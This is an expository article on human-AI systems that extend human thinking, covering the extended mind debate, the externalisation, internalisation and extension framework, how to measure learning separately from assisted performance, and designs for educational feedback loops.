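# Human-AI systems that extend human thinking, and when they help people learn

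## What it means for a person and an AI to think as one system

A tightly coupled human-AI system consists of a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) program that continually respond to each other during a task, so that the program affects both how the person thinks and what they produce. A student who works through a proof with a chatbot, changing course at each reply, forms such a system with it, but one who just pastes in the question and copies out the answer does not. Philosophers, computer scientists and education researchers treat the closest of these pairings as a single cognitive system with abilities of its own. They want to know whether the pair performs better than either would alone, and what the person can do once they stop using the program.

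*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) assesses the human-AI system separately from the human, because a team can produce better work with an AI while its members lose the skills they would need to supervise or replace the AI.

The idea dates from the early 1960s. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) hoped for brains and computers "coupled together very tightly", with people setting the goals and judging the results while machines did the routine work in between. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, the engineer Engelbart (1963) proposed that researchers treat a trained person and that person's tools, language and methods as one system, and redesign it as a whole.

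### Externalisation, internalisation and extension

Much of the current vocabulary comes from *AI Extenders*, a 2019 paper by Hernández-Orallo and Vold that uses translation as its example. Suppose a woman needs a novel translated into another language. She can give the whole text to a batch translator, a program that returns a complete translation. This is externalisation, in which the program does the task in her place and the result can be only as good as the program.

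She might also read the output closely, notice some elegant phrasings, and use them in her own translations. This is internalisation, because she has learned a method from the machine and can now apply it without the machine's help.

She could instead work regularly with an interactive translator, sentence by sentence. After a while she hands over the easy passages, keeps the ones she expects the program to get wrong, and repairs output that makes no sense. Hernández-Orallo and Vold call this extension, and they argue that even someone who knows the languages only a little will translate much better this way than either she or the program could alone. They offer no measurements, and a person with a little French may have nothing to add to a strong translation program, but the example still shows how the arrangements differ.

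Their notation is worth having. Let A be the person and E the tool.

- A ← E: the tool replaces the person. This is externalisation in its plainest form.
- A + E: the person and the tool work as a team of two. They may do very well together, but nobody has designed the tool to change how the person thinks.
- A[E]: the person extended by the tool, which now works as part of that person's own thinking.
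- A[∅]: the same person after the tool has gone.

Whether a person and an AI form a team (A + E) or the AI extends the person (A[E]) depends on how closely they interact and how autonomous the AI is. In A[E], the AI does not pursue the task independently; the person controls it and fits its contributions together. The difference affects who gets credit, for example. Hernández-Orallo and Vold hold that whatever A[E] creates should belong to the person alone, whereas in a team the person and the AI would share it. They admit that the line between the two arrangements blurs.

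They then define a cognitive extender as an external element, physical or virtual, that is coupled to someone so as to "enable, aid, enhance, or improve cognition", provided that "all – or more than – its positive effect is lost" when the element is absent. An AI extender is a cognitive extender that runs on AI.

The condition about absence rules out learning. A new word or a rule of thumb improves a person's thinking, but it stays in the head, so it doesn't count as an extension. A drug that sharpens attention fails for a different reason, which is that it acts inside the head. A calculator meets the condition because its user has to learn only how to use the buttons, and loses its help with arithmetic when the battery dies. The condition rests on a philosophical view that a well-integrated outside tool can be a working part of the mind, so that losing the tool means losing what it did.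 The words "or more than" cover atrophy, in which the person ends up worse without the tool than before ever using it.

### Extension in education

In *The Interplay of Learning, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2024), Mutlu Cukurova, a professor at University College London, applies the same three terms to education but defines extension differently. The paper places the terms on a chart with two axes, the degree of automation and the degree of control that people keep. Externalisation combines high automation with low human control, internalisation combines low automation with high control, and extension combines high automation with high control.

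In this scheme, the task that an educational AI externalises is often the teacher's. Cukurova's main examples are intelligent tutoring systems, programs that choose exercises and give feedback as a tutor would, and he cites good evidence that they raise test scores. These programs replace some of the tutor's work, but the learner still solves the problems. When a student has a chatbot write an essay, the chatbot replaces the learner's work instead. Both count as externalisation, but there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect on learning.

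As an example of internalisation, Cukurova describes his research group's work on students solving problems together. The software transcribes the students' discussion and labels the moments when they had difficulty. The students then receive the transcript, the labels and an explanation of how the model made its predictions, so that they can judge for themselves when to ignore the model. Such a model should "fade away" as the students get better at what it models.

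In Cukurova's account, extension requires the person to become more competent at the task the more they interact with the system. Good joint results are not enough. Both sides should change through the interaction, and the whole should achieve more than its parts. He calls this hybrid intelligence, and in 2024 he thought education research had yet to produce substantial work on it. Most projects divided tasks between people and machines to get more done. His example is qualitative coding, in which researchers read interviews and label passages. A language model can produce the labels faster, but researchers code partly to understand their material, and a finished set of labels does not give them that understanding.

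So the two definitions of the same word conflict. If a learner's competence grows through using a tool, some of the benefit remains when the tool is taken away, so by Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition the tool was not a cognitive extender, or at least not purely one. If the whole benefit disappears with the tool, the tool meets their definition but fails Cukurova's requirement that some benefit remain.

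The definitions differ partly because they serve different purposes. Hernández-Orallo and Vold want to identify the tools that function as part of someone's mind, whether or not that is good for the person, while Cukurova describes what educators ought to build. Hernández-Orallo and Vold also place extenders on a continuum between full externalisation and full internalisation, which leaves room for mixed cases. For example, when a student's licence for simulation software expires, the student may lose the ability to run simulations (extension in the strict sense) but keep a better grasp of the physics (internalisation). Cukurova's "extension" is then best read as a mixture of the two, in which the internalised share grows over time.

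### Effects with a technology and effects of it

In education research, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, distinguished effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person works in partnership with the machine, from effects *of* it, which are later changes in what that person can do without the machine. Salomon (1990), in *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, had already described effects of a technology as "durable and generalizable cognitive residues". In the translation example, the better text that the woman and the program produce together is an effect with the technology, and the phrasing she still uses on paper a month later is an effect of it.

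Salomon and colleagues argued that both effects depend on what they called mindful engagement in the partnership. In *Person-plus*, Perkins gives some evidence for this in the case of "effects with". He disputes what he calls the "fingertip effect", the belief that people will take advantage of a support system as soon as it becomes available. Students with word processors could easily have reorganised whole essays, but they mostly corrected spelling and grammar, made small changes of style, and printed out nice copies.

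Perkins also questions what should count as learning. If a student has a well-organised notebook on the Norman Conquest, most theories of learning would count only what is in the student's head, the "person-solo". Perkins proposes treating the student and the notebook as one system, the "person-plus", which has learned whatever is in either the student's head or the notebook. On this view, knowledge counts according to how easily the student can get at it, wherever it is stored. He concedes that the idea has limits, since a good index is not the same as a good memory.

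If Perkins is right, a learner who does better with an AI has in one sense learned something, and researchers who test the learner alone have chosen to measure the person's ability rather than the partnership's. There are decent reasons to do so: tools fail, their owners change or withdraw them, and a person needs some knowledge of the subject to notice when the tool is wrong. But Salomon and colleagues left both options open. One view of intelligence emphasises the improved performance of the partnership, and the other emphasises the residue, which they described as the part that education values.

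Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, classifies tools by how they affect what users can do without them. A complementary tool leaves users with abilities that last after the tool is gone. A competitive tool weakens users' unaided abilities and makes them more dependent with use. Maps are complementary because people who navigate with them retain knowledge of the terrain. Satellite navigation, by contrast, gives directions but hides how it computes them, and studies associate it with poorer spatial memory. Krakauer attributes the difference to transparency, the fraction of a tool's workings that a user can reconstruct. Expert abacus users can calculate on an imagined abacus because the whole mechanism of a real one is visible.

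### Measuring what a learner keeps

Psychologists have long distinguished performance, which is what someone does during a task with whatever support is available, from learning, which is a lasting change in what that person can do independently. A student who crams the night before an exam may do well and remember little a month later. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) criticizes research on AI in education for often confusing the two. It cites a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 69 studies to measure the effect of ChatGPT and similar tools on "student learning", and reported a large improvement in "academic performance". Yan and colleagues think this improvement probably reflects success at the immediate task.

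Researchers need at least three scores to distinguish what learners achieve with an AI from what they can do without it. The assisted score measures what learners achieve while using the AI. The immediate unassisted score comes from a test without the AI straight afterwards, and the delayed unassisted score comes from another such test days, weeks or months later. Researchers may add a transfer test, with problems of a new type, to find out whether learners can apply what they know beyond the examples they practised.

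The delayed score is better evidence of learning than the immediate one. The immediate score can overstate learning, because learners may forget within a week what they could still recall after ten minutes. It can also understate learning. Riva and colleagues note that people who do worse just after an assistant disappears may have lost motivation or may still be adjusting to the change, so a poor result in the first few minutes does not establish that they have lost a skill.

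Any of these scores also needs a comparison group that did the same task without the AI or with another form of help. Learners improve with practice anyway, so a higher score on a later test isn't enough to show that the AI helped. Ideally, researchers assign people to the groups at random, because otherwise one group may end up with more of the motivated or weaker students.

Because tests use different scales, researchers usually report the difference between groups in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. An effect of 0.2 SD would move an average student from the 50th to about the 58th percentile. Riva and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 52 software developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. On a quiz afterwards, the group with AI averaged about 50% and the group without it 67%. This 17-point gap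 was 0.74 SD, meaning the average developer who learned without AI scored higher than roughly three quarters of those who used it.

A hypothetical learner scores 50 out of 100 on a test alone and 80 with an AI, so the benefit of the AI is 30 points. After using the AI for some weeks, she takes an equally hard test without it.

| Score without the AI | Points lost from 80 | Change from the original 50 | Result |
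|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | +10 | Partial internalisation |
| 50 | 30 | 0 | Pure extension |
| 40 | 40 | −10 | Atrophy |

Suppose a person scores 50 on a task before using an AI and 80 with it, and is then tested after the AI is removed. If she scores 80, she has fully internalised the benefit. If she scores 60, she has kept a third of it, and to that extent the AI taught her. If she scores 50, she has lost exactly what the AI added, which meets the definition of a cognitive extender but is not the outcome Cukurova wants. If she scores 40, she has lost more than the AI added, and if the drop lasts, she has become dependent on the tool. In symbols, where A is her original score, A[E] her score with the AI and A[∅] her score after its removal, the benefit is A[E] − A and the loss is A[E] − A[∅]. The tool counts as an extender when the loss is at least as large as the benefit.

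The table has no comparison group, and adding one can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that similar students practised for the same weeks without AI and reached 65. Even the learner who rose to 60 would then be 5 points behind them, or 0.25 SD if the standard deviation is 20 points. She has internalised something but learned less than she could have. Riva and colleagues report two terms that distinguish such cases from atrophy. "Deskilling" is the loss of a competence somebody already had, and "never-skilling" is the failure to acquire it. Never-skilling is the more likely danger for students because they have fewer skills to lose, and a before-and-after test without a comparison group would miss it.

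Researchers also can't tell from these scores whether the AI extended the learner's thinking or replaced it. If the AI wrote every answer, she would also score 80 with it and perhaps 50 without. To separate A[E] from A ← E, researchers have to look at how she worked. They also need the AI's score on its own. If the AI alone would have scored 90, a joint score of 80 means that the pair did worse than the AI would have, even though its help raised the learner's score. Researchers call the result synergy only when the pair outscores both the person and the AI working alone.

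What decides whether she ends at 60, 50 or 40? Krakauer has a simple mathematical model of it. Let *c* be competence without the tool, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *x* be the share of the steps in a task that the person hands over. Competence then changes at the rate

*r*(1 − *x*)(*m* − *c*) − *μxc*

The first term is practice. It grows with the share of steps the person still performs and shrinks as competence, *c*, approaches a ceiling *m*, which Krakauer equates with the tool's transparency. The second term is erosion, which grows with the share of steps handed over, *x*. The constants *r* and *μ* set the speed of practice and erosion, respectively. Competence settles where the two terms balance. In the simple case where *r* equals *μ* and the tool is fully transparent (*m* = 1), this happens at *c* = 1 − *x*. A learner who starts at 0.5 and hands over 40% of the steps rises to 0.6.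 At 50% she stays at 0.5, and at 60% she falls to 0.4.

Those percentages depend on constants chosen for convenience, so they don't predict anything about real students. In the model, pure extension occurs only when practice and erosion cancel out, and a small change in how much someone delegates leads to learning or atrophy instead. In Krakauer's full version, *x* also varies, because people use the tool more often once their competence falls below a certain threshold. A learner who has begun to lose competence will therefore tend to delegate more of the work and lose more competence.

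## When an outside tool counts as part of a person's mind

According to the extended mind thesis, some of a person's thinking can take place outside the body, in tools they use in the right way. Hernández-Orallo and Vold built their definition of a cognitive extender on this thesis. If the thesis is true, a student who works closely with an AI may think with it in much the same sense that she thinks with her brain; otherwise, the AI only helps her think.

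*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) is the best-known defence of the thesis that an outside tool can be part of a person's mind. Clark believed the thesis more strongly than Chalmers did, and the paper lists them in that order.

### The parity argument

Their first example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. To find out whether a shape fits, a player can rotate it in imagination, which takes about a second, or press a button that rotates it on the screen, which takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who calculated these times, found that players often press the button to learn whether a shape will fit, and not only to move it into place. Clark and Chalmers add an imaginary player whose brain implant rotates shapes as fast as the button does. They then argue roughly as follows:

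1. Rotating a shape in imagination is a cognitive process.
2. Rotating it with the implant would be a cognitive process too.
3. The button does the same job as the implant, but outside the head.
4. The skull can't serve as the dividing line, because the dispute is about whether thinking stops at the skull.
5. So when a player uses the button to work out whether a shape fits, the rotation on the screen is part of the player's thinking.

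Philosophers call the general rule behind this argument the parity principle. Under this principle, something in the world counts as part of the cognitive process when it does a job that we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head.

So far the argument concerns only processes. Clark and Chalmers extend it to beliefs with the story of Inga and Otto, who both want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. The argument continues:

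6. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the information was in her memory, ready to guide her.
7. The entry in Otto's notebook does for him what Inga's memory does for her.
8. So Otto also believed it before he looked it up, and part of that belief was in the notebook.

The philosopher Gertler calls this half of the argument the more contentious. A critic can say that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and that he learns where the museum is when he reads it. Clark and Chalmers answer that this adds a pointless step to the explanation of nearly everything Otto does, just as it would be pointless to explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.

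They don't count every tool as part of the mind, however. One objection is that real cognitive abilities go wherever the person goes, while a person can easily lose or put down a tool. Clark and Chalmers accept that reliability matters but deny that only the brain is reliable enough. In later work, which Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, quote and attack, Clark gives three rough conditions:

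- **Constant availability:** the resource is reliably there, and the person typically uses it.
- **Automatic endorsement:** the person accepts what it provides more or less without checking, as with a clear memory.
- **Easy access:** the person can get at the information whenever it is needed.

An occasional failure does no harm, since the brain also loses abilities for a while in sleep or drunkenness.

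### Depending on a tool and thinking with it

Supporters of "embedded cognition" claim only that thinking depends causally on tools. For example, people multiply better with paper, and what they write affects what they think next. The extended mind thesis is the stronger claim that the paper is literally part of the thinking. Clark and Chalmers compare this to a fish that swims efficiently by using eddies in the water, some of which it makes with its own tail. On the stronger view, the fish and the eddies together are the swimming machine, rather than the fish simply depending on the eddies.

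Adams and Aizawa accept that thinking can depend on outside tools, but they deny that this makes the tools part of the mind. They argue that "X is coupled to Y" does not imply "X is part of Y", and they call this inference the coupling-constitution fallacy. Their opening example is a pencil, which does not think that 2 + 2 = 4 just because it is coupled to a mathematician. Similarly, a nerve that makes a muscle contract is coupled to the muscle but is not part of it. A rock does not become part of someone's memory just because they always carry it, use it a lot and trust it completely.

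Adams and Aizawa argue that we need a "mark of the cognitive", an account of what makes any process cognitive, to know whether a notebook is part of somebody's mind. They admit that psychology has no established account, and they propose two conditions. First, cognition must involve content that is not derived from convention. A stop sign means "stop" only because people agreed that it would, and the ink in Otto's notebook also gets its meaning from convention, but nobody had to agree on what Otto's thoughts mean. Second, cognitive processes follow their own causal patterns, such as the psychological laws of how people form and recall memories, which notebooks don't follow. Piredda (2017), who defends extended cognition in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, notes that Adams and Aizawa consider it possible but think it doesn't actually occur.

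One reply, from Adams and Maher in *Cognitive Spread*, is that the argument never commits the fallacy. This seems right for the Otto case. Clark and Chalmers argue from what the notebook does, which is store an address and guide Otto to it, and the rock does neither. Adams and Maher still think the objection raises a good question about when cognition spreads across a tightly coupled system. They answer that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what it means. That would be a demanding test for a student and a chatbot, since normally only the student answers for what they write.

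Clark also disputes the first condition. He notes that people can solve problems by picturing overlapping circles that stand for sets. Convention gives these circles their meaning, but picturing them is surely cognitive. Adams and Aizawa reply that although circles on paper get their meaning from convention, a mental image of them may get its meaning another way.

Clark objects to the second condition by suggesting that notebooks and brains may follow common principles if we describe both as storing, transforming and retrieving information. Adams and Aizawa answer that brains can process language, recognise faces in varying conditions and drive cars, whereas DVD players and digital cameras cannot. AI systems can now do all three, so these examples no longer distinguish brains from machines. Adams and Aizawa's argument could still hold, because a language model may process language by different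 principles from a brain.

Much of the disagreement is about how much detail to use when describing what the tool does. Otto's notebook and Inga's memory do the same job if the description is general, but not if it includes the details a memory researcher would want, such as rates of forgetting and typical errors. Neither level of detail is obviously the right one for deciding what counts as part of a mind.

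A middle position relies on Adams and Aizawa's distinction between an extended cognitive *system* and extended *cognition*, which Shapiro (2009) highlights in *Review of F. Adams, K. Aizawa, The bounds of cognition*. A car is a machine that burns fuel, though the fuel burns only in the engine. Similarly, a student and an AI could form one cognitive system even if all the cognition happened in the student. Researchers who measure the pair's performance need to claim only that the two form one system.

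### Tools that do what no brain could

The parity principle works best when the tool does something that brains also do, such as remembering an address. Hernández-Orallo and Vold point out that it fails for tools that give people completely new abilities, because there is no brain process to compare them with. If a program finds a pattern across ten million medical records, we can't ask whether this resembles what doctors do in their heads, since no doctor could do it. A defender of the principle could imagine the program as an implant, as Clark and Chalmers did with Tetris, but it's much less clear what we should say about such an implant than about one that rotates shapes.

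This matters for AI because people often use it to do things they can't. If parity were the only argument, an AI could extend the mind only by replacing abilities that people have or used to have.

Later philosophers, including John Sutton, therefore argued from complementarity, the idea that a tool can belong to a person's thinking because it works differently from the brain and the two fit together. In a long multiplication, the person applies the rules while paper preserves the intermediate results, which are hard to hold in memory. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes Robert Wilson and Clark's description of "hybrid processes" whose inner and outer contributions are very different in nature, "yet deeply integrated and complementary". *From computers to cultivation* gives the example of devices that turn visual information into sound or touch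 so that blind people can explore their surroundings.

Complementarity needs some account of how a tool is integrated with a person's thinking, or every useful object would count as part of the mind. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* describes two answers. Some philosophers think integration depends on the tool's causal role. Others, including Richard Menary, think it depends on how people physically manipulate the tool as part of a practised routine, such as working down a column of figures with a pencil.

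Richard Heersmink treats integration as a matter of degree along several dimensions. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) summarises these dimensions, which include how durable and reliable the connection is, how much the person trusts the tool, how information flows between them, how well the tool fits that particular person, and how much using it changes the person. A tool can score high on some dimensions and low on others, so nobody has to find the exact point at which it becomes part of the mind. However, the question of whether a tool is part of someone's mind may then no longer have a yes-or-no answer. Adams and Aizawa would also still object that even very close coupling does not make a tool part of the mind.

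### Testing a chatbot against the conditions

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, an essay in *Nature Communications*, Clark (2025) writes that it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems that include non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how we see both the threats and the promises of AI. But even if people generally think with tools, a particular chatbot may not meet the conditions for counting as part of a particular student's mind.

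**Availability** depends mostly on the student. A chatbot on a phone is within reach about as often as Otto's notebook, and typing a question is easy. A student who consults it all day might meet the condition, but one who opens it twice a week for homework does not "typically" use it. Schools can forbid the chatbot, and its provider can change or withdraw it. Access is also harder for beginners, who may not know what to ask.

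Chatbots do less well on **reliability**. Otto's notebook contains the same address each time he opens it, whereas a chatbot composes a new answer. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues report asking ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa. In March 2023 it answered 1815, almost three centuries after his death, and in July it answered 1502. It also invented a journal article on the extended mind. Newer chatbots are far better, but they still differ from the notebook because Otto wrote his entries himself after learning the facts, while nobody has checked a chatbot's new answer before the student reads it.

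**Personalisation** gives AI a stronger claim than a shop-bought notebook to be part of a person's mind. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expected AI extenders to build a model of their users and adapt to them. Their example is a program that notices which words someone tends to use just before making a compelling argument, and suggests those words to prompt more such arguments. They also warned that this adaptation could be dangerous, because companies may design extenders whose abilities grow faster than the user's, until the user loses control of the partnership.

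**Transparency in use** means that people stop noticing a tool and focus on the task, as a carpenter focuses on the nail and not the hammer. Heersmink and colleagues think that chatbots soon become transparent in this way, because the interface is simple and the answers are easy to read. But chatbots are opaque in another sense, because users can't tell what data went into them or why they gave a particular answer. Krakauer's "transparency", the share of a tool's workings that a user can reconstruct, is close to this second sense. A chatbot can therefore feel like part of a user's own thinking even though the user learns very little about how it gets its results.

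Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo doubt that transparency in use is still a good sign of integration. With a hammer or a cane, a smooth experience suggests that the tool is responding only to the user's intentions. They contrast this with a smart tennis racket that anticipates the player's movements and changes them without her noticing. She may feel completely absorbed in the game, but this smooth experience no longer shows that she is in control.

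### Trust

Automatic endorsement is the most problematic condition for chatbots. Clark contrasts it with how people usually examine others' opinions before accepting them. A chatbot resembles another person in that it answers questions in sentences and can be wrong about almost anything. A student meets the condition by accepting the chatbot's answers without checking them, so careful students don't meet it.

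Heersmink and colleagues argue that users should match their trust to how trustworthy the system is, and that chatbots make this difficult in two ways. First, users have little evidence for judging a chatbot's trustworthiness. When experts disagree, laypeople can look at their track records, their biases and what other experts think of them. Users of a language model usually don't know which subjects its training data covered well or what biases the data contained, and even specialists can't fully explain a particular answer.

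The second difficulty is that chatbots invite trust for bad reasons. They write fluently and confidently in the first person, whether or not their answers are true. Some philosophers hold that we may believe what an intelligible speaker tells us unless we have reason to doubt it, on the grounds that intelligible speech normally comes from a rational source. Heersmink and colleagues observe that someone who applies this rule to a chatbot will believe its errors too.

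They recommend that chatbots cite sources, indicate how confident they are and remind users that a chatbot is a statistical model. These features would help people trust a chatbot appropriately, but they also interrupt the conversation, which makes the chatbot less transparent in use and, on that dimension, less integrated with the user's thinking.

Learners are particularly badly placed to catch errors because doing so often takes knowledge they lack. If a program dated a Leonardo painting to 1815, a historian would notice the mistake, but a child might copy it down. An expert who has spent years seeing where a program fails may reach something like justified automatic endorsement, but a beginner who trusts it as readily lacks that experience.

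One could drop the condition or require only that the trust be justified. Clark's version describes how memory works for most people, who don't usually check what they clearly remember, and was not meant as advice on how to study.

### "Midtended" cognition

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think generative AI doesn't fit the older theories at all, because those theories assume that only the person generates anything new. In their opening example, a speaker trying to describe the philosopher Deleuze's writing can't find the right word. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker accepts it and finishes the sentence. The word came from someone else but expresses an opinion the speaker already had. An AI could supply such words continually.

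The term "midtended cognition" combines "intended" and "extended". Midtended cognition occurs when an AI's contributions become part of how a person intentionally produces something, while the person keeps some sense of authorship over the result. Working side by side isn't enough, because the AI's contributions have to enter the person's own loop of producing and revising.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe these interactions along two dimensions. Width is how much the AI takes into account, from the last word typed up to everything the person has ever written or read. Depth is how finely the person's and the AI's contributions interlock. Asking a chatbot for a paragraph and then reading it is an exchange of complete units, which they call conversation. Midtended cognition is deeper, with contributions interlocking at the level of single words or strokes of a drawing. Code completion,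 in which a program suggests how to continue a line while the programmer types, comes close to it, as does jazz improvisation between people. On this account, most student use of chatbots is not midtended, however frequent it is.

The definition requires the AI's contributions to be *constitutive* of the person's intentional process, but neither interlocking loops nor a sense of authorship proves that they are. Adams and Aizawa would recognise this weakness. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo acknowledge that people may adopt a suggestion because it is what they were about to write, but also out of laziness or a fear that their own work is worse. A student could sincerely feel that an essay is hers even if she couldn't have written half of its sentences.

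### Can a language model have an extended mind?

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) asked whether an outside store of information can extend a language model. This is separate from the usual question of whether the model extends its user.

They built a system called Digital Andy to answer questions about Clark's philosophy. They split 58 of his publications, nearly a million words, into passages and stored these in a database. When a user asks a question, an application finds the passages closest in meaning to it and sends them with the question to a GPT-3.5 model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The database resembles Otto's notebook because it holds information outside the network that uses it.

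Smart and colleagues found two problems with the comparison. One was that the database was partly redundant. Without it, the model responded to "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the Germanic origins of the name. But when they told it to impersonate Clark, it identified Otto correctly without any retrieved passages, so it must have held some of the information already. They concluded that this doesn't matter as long as the model uses the passages. Inga could have remembered the museum's address, but if she looks it up in a notebook, the notebook can play the same role for her as for Otto. Likewise, someone who multiplies 777 by 999 on paper may still be able to do it mentally.

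The other problem was agency. Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas Digital Andy's model never decides to consult the database. The application searches it and gives the model the results. Smart and colleagues therefore concluded that Digital Andy is *not* an extended system. In a footnote, they add that they disagree about how important this is and that the argument represents the view of Smart, the lead author. The argument applies only to models that receive information passively. Newer systems look much more like Otto when they are built to act on their own, as some search when they estimate that their own answer would be poor and others call on outside tools without an explicit instruction.

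### Why an extender must not act on its own

Hernández-Orallo and Vold call an extender's lack of autonomy "crucial", because a tool that pursues the task itself is a teammate (A + E) or a replacement (A ← E), not an extension of the person (A[E]). Clark, quoted in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, also puts the person at the centre. He says that human thinking can extend into the environment, but the organism remains its core and, for now, its most active element.

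Many current AI systems are agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. Suppose a student asks one to analyse the data from her experiment. It picks a statistical method, writes and runs the code, corrects its mistakes and returns a report. By Hernández-Orallo and Vold's standard, this is externalisation, even if the agent is always available and she trusts it completely. If she writes the analysis herself and uses the same model to suggest the next line, it may extend her thinking. Whether a system is an AI extender therefore depends on how a person uses it.

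"Autonomy" also has a stricter meaning. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, deny that language models are autonomous agents, because the models don't produce and maintain themselves as organisms do and don't generate their own goals. But a system without autonomy in this biological sense can still do a whole assignment by itself, and that ability is what matters for Hernández-Orallo and Vold's purpose.

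Their condition is hard to reconcile with their own examples. They allow that a parent can sometimes extend a child's thinking, and that the same may happen between very close friends, yet parents are autonomous. The condition may depend on whether the helper acts autonomously on the particular task, or on whether the person being helped still directs it. The second reading would include more AI agents, since a student might closely direct a program that could have worked alone. It would also fit Cukurova's view that high automation should be combined with high human control.

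By Smart and colleagues' argument, an AI agent that decides for itself when to consult outside resources is a better candidate for having an extended mind and a worse candidate for being part of someone else's. If the agent asks a student a question, one could even describe the student as part of the agent's extended mind, the way a notebook can be part of a person's.

### What this means for learning

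Both sides expect Otto to fail to find the museum if he loses his notebook. Clark and Chalmers would say he has lost some of his beliefs, while Adams and Aizawa would say he has lost a useful object. Similarly, they could agree on every score a student gets with and without an AI and still disagree about whether the AI was part of her mind. Arguments about parity or the mark of the cognitive therefore can't be used to predict what she will remember next month.

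The dispute affects how people interpret the scores. If the AI is part of a student's mind, taking it away looks more like an injury than a fair test. Whether schools should treat it that way is partly an ethical question.

Educators can study how students and AI divide work without settling whether the AI is part of a student's mind. In a related tradition called *distributed cognition*, researchers study how people, tools and established practices share a task. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* uses this approach to examine how an AI changes what a student does, for example when a response leads her to reframe a problem or question an assumption.

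Under Clark and Chalmers's account, a tool can extend people's thinking even if they can manage without it. Inga's notebook can extend hers although she knows the address. Their account therefore gives some support to Cukurova's hope that extension and learning can go together. Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition does not, because it excludes a notebook that Inga could lose without doing any worse.

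Clark and Chalmers also point out that people learn with tools from childhood, and suggest that the brain develops in ways that complement them. Language is their main example. So even the "unaided" student in an experiment brings abilities she developed with words, books and diagrams. Relying on them may have made her a better thinker, so reliance on a tool during learning doesn't by itself show that the tool did harm.

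Still, some of the conditions for extension seem to work against learning. Salomon and colleagues thought people benefit from a partnership with a machine when they engage with it mindfully. When people endorse a tool's output automatically, they accept it without much thought, and when the tool is transparent in use, they hardly notice it. A student who stops to ask why the AI chose a certain step is less smoothly coupled to it, but she has a better chance of learning to take that step herself.

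## How tightly coupled systems work, and whether they outperform their parts

A tightly coupled system works as a loop. The program observes a person, estimates what they know or are trying to do, and either intervenes or does nothing. The person responds, and both sides adjust before the next round. A student writing a proof with a chatbot may repeat this loop every minute, while a group that receives an analysis of its discussion after class repeats it once per lesson. The coupling is tighter when the rounds are shorter and when each side's next move depends more on the other's last one.

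### The steps of the loop

The loop begins with whatever the program can record. A chatbot gets only what the student types, says or uploads. Cukurova's research group has recorded much more from students working on open-ended design problems: video of their faces and gestures, the speed of their hands and the distance between them, activity logs from their electronics kits, their notes, and the emotions they reported. Software turns these records into measurements, such as how many faces are looking at the screen. Even a detailed record leaves out most of a student's thinking. A student who has stopped typing may be working on paper, stuck or looking out of the window.

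The program uses these measurements to estimate something it can't observe directly, such as how well the group is working together. To build such a model, researchers had experts watch the videos and rate the groups' competence, then trained software to predict the ratings. But a sign of good work may not be a cause of it. Cukurova warns that students who treated such a model as advice might hold eye contact for one more second, or click the resource button faster, without collaborating any better. Chatbots have a different problem. They infer what a student wants from what she asks, so she has to start with a fairly clear request, but people often work out what they mean during a conversation.

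Next, the program uses its estimate and the goal its designers set to select a hint, a question, a full answer or no response. Even when the estimate is correct, the choice can be poor. If the goal is for students to finish exercises quickly, the program may give the answer to a student who needed only another minute. Researchers have studied the timing of help in separate experiments.

The student then accepts the suggestion, changes it, rejects it or ignores it. She can go wrong by accepting a bad suggestion or rejecting a good one. She can also accept a good one without understanding it, which doesn't harm the joint result but teaches her nothing.

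Finally, the program uses her response as new evidence about her, and she changes how she solves such problems or how she uses the program. Errors can build up here. If she solves three equations with heavy hints, a program that counts only correct answers may record that she has mastered such equations, even though she has learned to wait for hints. In 2024 Cukurova wrote that AI systems could not update their models in real time from interactions with users. This was fairly accurate for the networks behind chatbots, but less so for intelligent tutoring systems, which had long adapted exercises to each student's level.

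### Four kinds of system, from loose to tight coupling

Cukurova's group gives students feedback after they have finished working together. The students see, for example, how much each member spoke and what kinds of interaction took place at different times. They decide how to respond at their next session, so the loop is slow and the coupling loose. One advantage of the delay is that they have time to compare the analysis with their own memory of the discussion. Cukurova reports that users often know the models are incomplete but still become more aware of what they do.

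Inge Molenaar, an education researcher, works on a tighter loop for children aged 8 to 14. Her subject is self-regulated learning, in which learners monitor their own progress and decide what to do next. In a profile from the Jacobs Foundation, she observes that most learning technologies "take over control and monitoring from learners". A child whose maths program picks every exercise gets practice in fractions, but none in deciding whether she has practised enough. Molenaar wants the program to hand this job back in stages, which she set out in a webinar for SoLAR (2021), a society for research on learning data:

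| Stage | What the AI does | What the learner does | What the dashboard is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI regulation | Monitors and controls | Knows that the AI is regulating | Making the learner aware of it |
| Co-regulation | Monitors and controls | Understands how the AI monitors | Demonstrating monitoring and control |
| Shared regulation | Monitors and proposes actions | Understands how to carry them out | Supporting the learner in doing so |
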